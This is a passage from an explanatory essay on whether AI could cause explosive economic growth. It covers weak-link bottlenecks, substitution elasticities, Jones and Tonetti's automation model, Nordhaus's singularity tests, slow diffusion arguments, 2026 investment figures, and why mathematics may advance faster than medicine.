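| 2% | up 0.5% | up 2% | up 8% |
| 50% | up 19% | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | up 78% | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

The middle column uses the same arithmetic as the battery project. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. This matches the table's first column. The same AI would double GDP if σ were 0.5 and raise it 16-fold if σ were 0.8. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for σ between capital and labour as a whole, but nobody has been able to measure it between human work and AI that can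 do most jobs.

The table also shows why weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it, since most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten.

### Why one model gives such different dates

Jones and Tonetti build this into a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas allow more automation. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

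These estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks companies had automated in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers may change.

Their slow forecast assumes that AI will continue the pattern of automation in American business as a whole. The fast forecast assumes that the whole economy will behave like the computer industry, which has automated unusually quickly. Even in the fast forecast, the explosion occurs only after AI has taken over the last weak links.

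Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this but expects automation sooner. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper had output only 4% higher by 2040 in its main scenario. Both economists are known for emphasising bottlenecks, yet the 13% growth in their fastest scenario would double an economy in under six years, which is extraordinary by historical standards.

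Another reply, from Binder, is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those who used to do the other nineteen could help with it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This answers the simple formula well, because that formula holds the other inputs fixed. It is less effective against Jones and Tonetti, whose model already lets workers move to where they are needed. It also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which could take years if, for example, an accountant had to learn surgery.

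Weak links might also make a jump in AI more dangerous. Jones points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link does a lot of damage. AI that was superhuman only at software might do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an explosion in growth was already on its way. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below one, the inputs that improve slowly hold growth back, as in Jones's argument. If σ is above one, the economy relies more and more on the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates even if technology improves at a steady rate.

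Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the technology improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Capital's income then rises by about 2% a year relative to labour's, not counting any extra capital that people accumulate. At that rate, capital's share would take about 150 years to rise from a third of all income to 90%. Investment would shorten that time, but people would still have decades of warning before a singularity of this kind.

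Nordhaus derived six predictions about what the data should show if a singularity were approaching. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, lists the first two: productivity growth should be speeding up, though it was slowing down, and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. Overcoming Bias reports that for four of the six, the best estimates pointed in the opposite direction. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the forum post takes to mean not before 2100.

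The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about AI, because they are based on σ staying the same. A spreadsheet replaces some of an accountant's work, whereas AI that could do the whole job would be a much closer substitute for the accountant. If AI raised σ from below one to above it, economists could not predict the change from past trends. They could still use the tests to follow what happens next, and a rapid rise in capital's share of income would be a clear sign of change. There is no such sign in the share of US output that goes to information technology, which Jones shows has stayed below 5% since 1985 because computers became cheaper about as fast as people found uses for them.

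### Slow diffusion

Another argument for gradual change concerns how people adopt technology. Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, presents the case that he and Sayash Kapoor made in a 2025 essay of the same name. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of habits and organisations. In programming, for example, large language models were the invention, AI code editors are a product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

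A sudden improvement in models shortens only the first stage. Factories and offices took about 50 years to reorganise around electricity, according to Jones, and computers took about as long to change the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any one model can settle the question. In their later guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, they find it strange that many people became interested in the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. They also say their worldview is worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, though they accept that it may seem almost tautological. That makes the general thesis hard to test, but its claim about speed is easily tested, because it would be wrong if companies reorganised around AI within a few years.

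The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, because an industrial explosion that doubled its output every year would also look gradual at first if it started as a thousandth of the economy.

Binder makes the more important objection. He expects AI able to do a whole job to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. Companies had to redesign their factories to use electric motors, but they only have to explain the work to a new engineer. He adds that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

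If AI does become that independent, Binder's comparison is better than the one with electricity. But skilled workers face delays too. Even an excellent foreign surgeon may have to pass exams and wait for a licence before operating. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest in professions where the law or the consequences of a mistake require someone to take responsibility.

### What the economy shows so far

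AI had hardly changed measured productivity by 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Because they expected output to rise less than productivity, they also expected to employ slightly fewer people.

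Economists' forecasts are modest too, though they vary a lot. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's forecast effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, which would make it a poor guide to the effects of a jump in AI.

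Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports an estimate that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the US economy, and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. That growth mostly reflects how much more AI a dollar buys. The number of transistors a dollar buys also rose enormously, but people did not get richer at anything like the same rate.

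Investment is the one figure that resembles a boom. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the five largest cloud-computing companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, and a recent paper estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. Binder's model also begins with an investment boom, but in robots and automated factories, whereas the current spending is largely on data centres. This spending shows what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

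The economy has not jumped, which both sides would have predicted. Jones expects decades of modest effects, and Binder expects nothing unusual until AI can do people's jobs. Their predictions will differ only if AI reaches that level. If growth then stayed near 2% for ten years, Binder would be wrong.

A real jump in technology could also fail to show up in GDP. If AI discovered a pill that prevented most cancers and cost as little as aspirin, spending on cancer treatment would fall, and GDP might hardly rise even though people lived much longer. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to mean what it does now.

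### Why mathematics can leap ahead of medicine

The mathematical results of 2026 came without a comparable burst of new medicines or buildings. Cunningham and colleagues offer an explanation by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In practice, they expect narrow capabilities to extend to other tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming.

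AI research needs only narrow capability to sustain its feedback loop. Suppose each round of better algorithms doubles an AI's narrow capability. The first round also raises its broad capability by 20%, but the percentage gain halves with each later round, perhaps because AI companies have little data on how people do messier work. After ten rounds, narrow capability has grown about a thousandfold and broad capability by about 46%. This would be an intelligence explosion with little direct effect on most people.

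Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this to their condition for acceleration. If the loops in AI research add up to 1.1, algorithms accelerate. But if each 1% improvement in algorithms also makes the next one 0.3% less effective at raising broad capability, the total for broad capability is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, which is too low for it to accelerate.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. For example, AI might make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields move slowly. But the acceleration might not stay narrow. An AI working only on its own algorithms could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help in medicine and construction.

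Even broadly capable AI would not remove the delays that come after research. For each technology, the table shows what a sudden improvement in AI could speed up immediately and what would then hold that technology back.

| Technology | What AI could speed up immediately | What would then set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | Almost nothing |
| Software | Writing programs and finding flaws | How fast people install and trust them |
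| Materials and batteries | Choosing which compounds to try | Making samples, testing them, building factories |
| Medicines | Choosing and designing drugs | Clinical trials and approval |
| Robots | The software that controls them | Factories and precision gearboxes |
| Buildings and power stations | Design and planning | Materials, construction and permits |

Only the items in the first two rows could change worldwide within weeks, because anyone can copy a proof or a program at almost no cost. Batteries and robots could still jump by AI Impacts' definition if the first good design were far better than anything before it, as the first atomic bomb was. But it would take years for large numbers of them to reach people.

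Some of these delays are easier to shorten than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, but a government could override it if it wanted to enough. In 2020, regulators approved the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists had designed them, largely because companies ran stages of testing and production at the same time. But those trials only had to show that people didn't fall ill over a few months, and a trial of a drug meant to delay dementia by ten years would take much longer.
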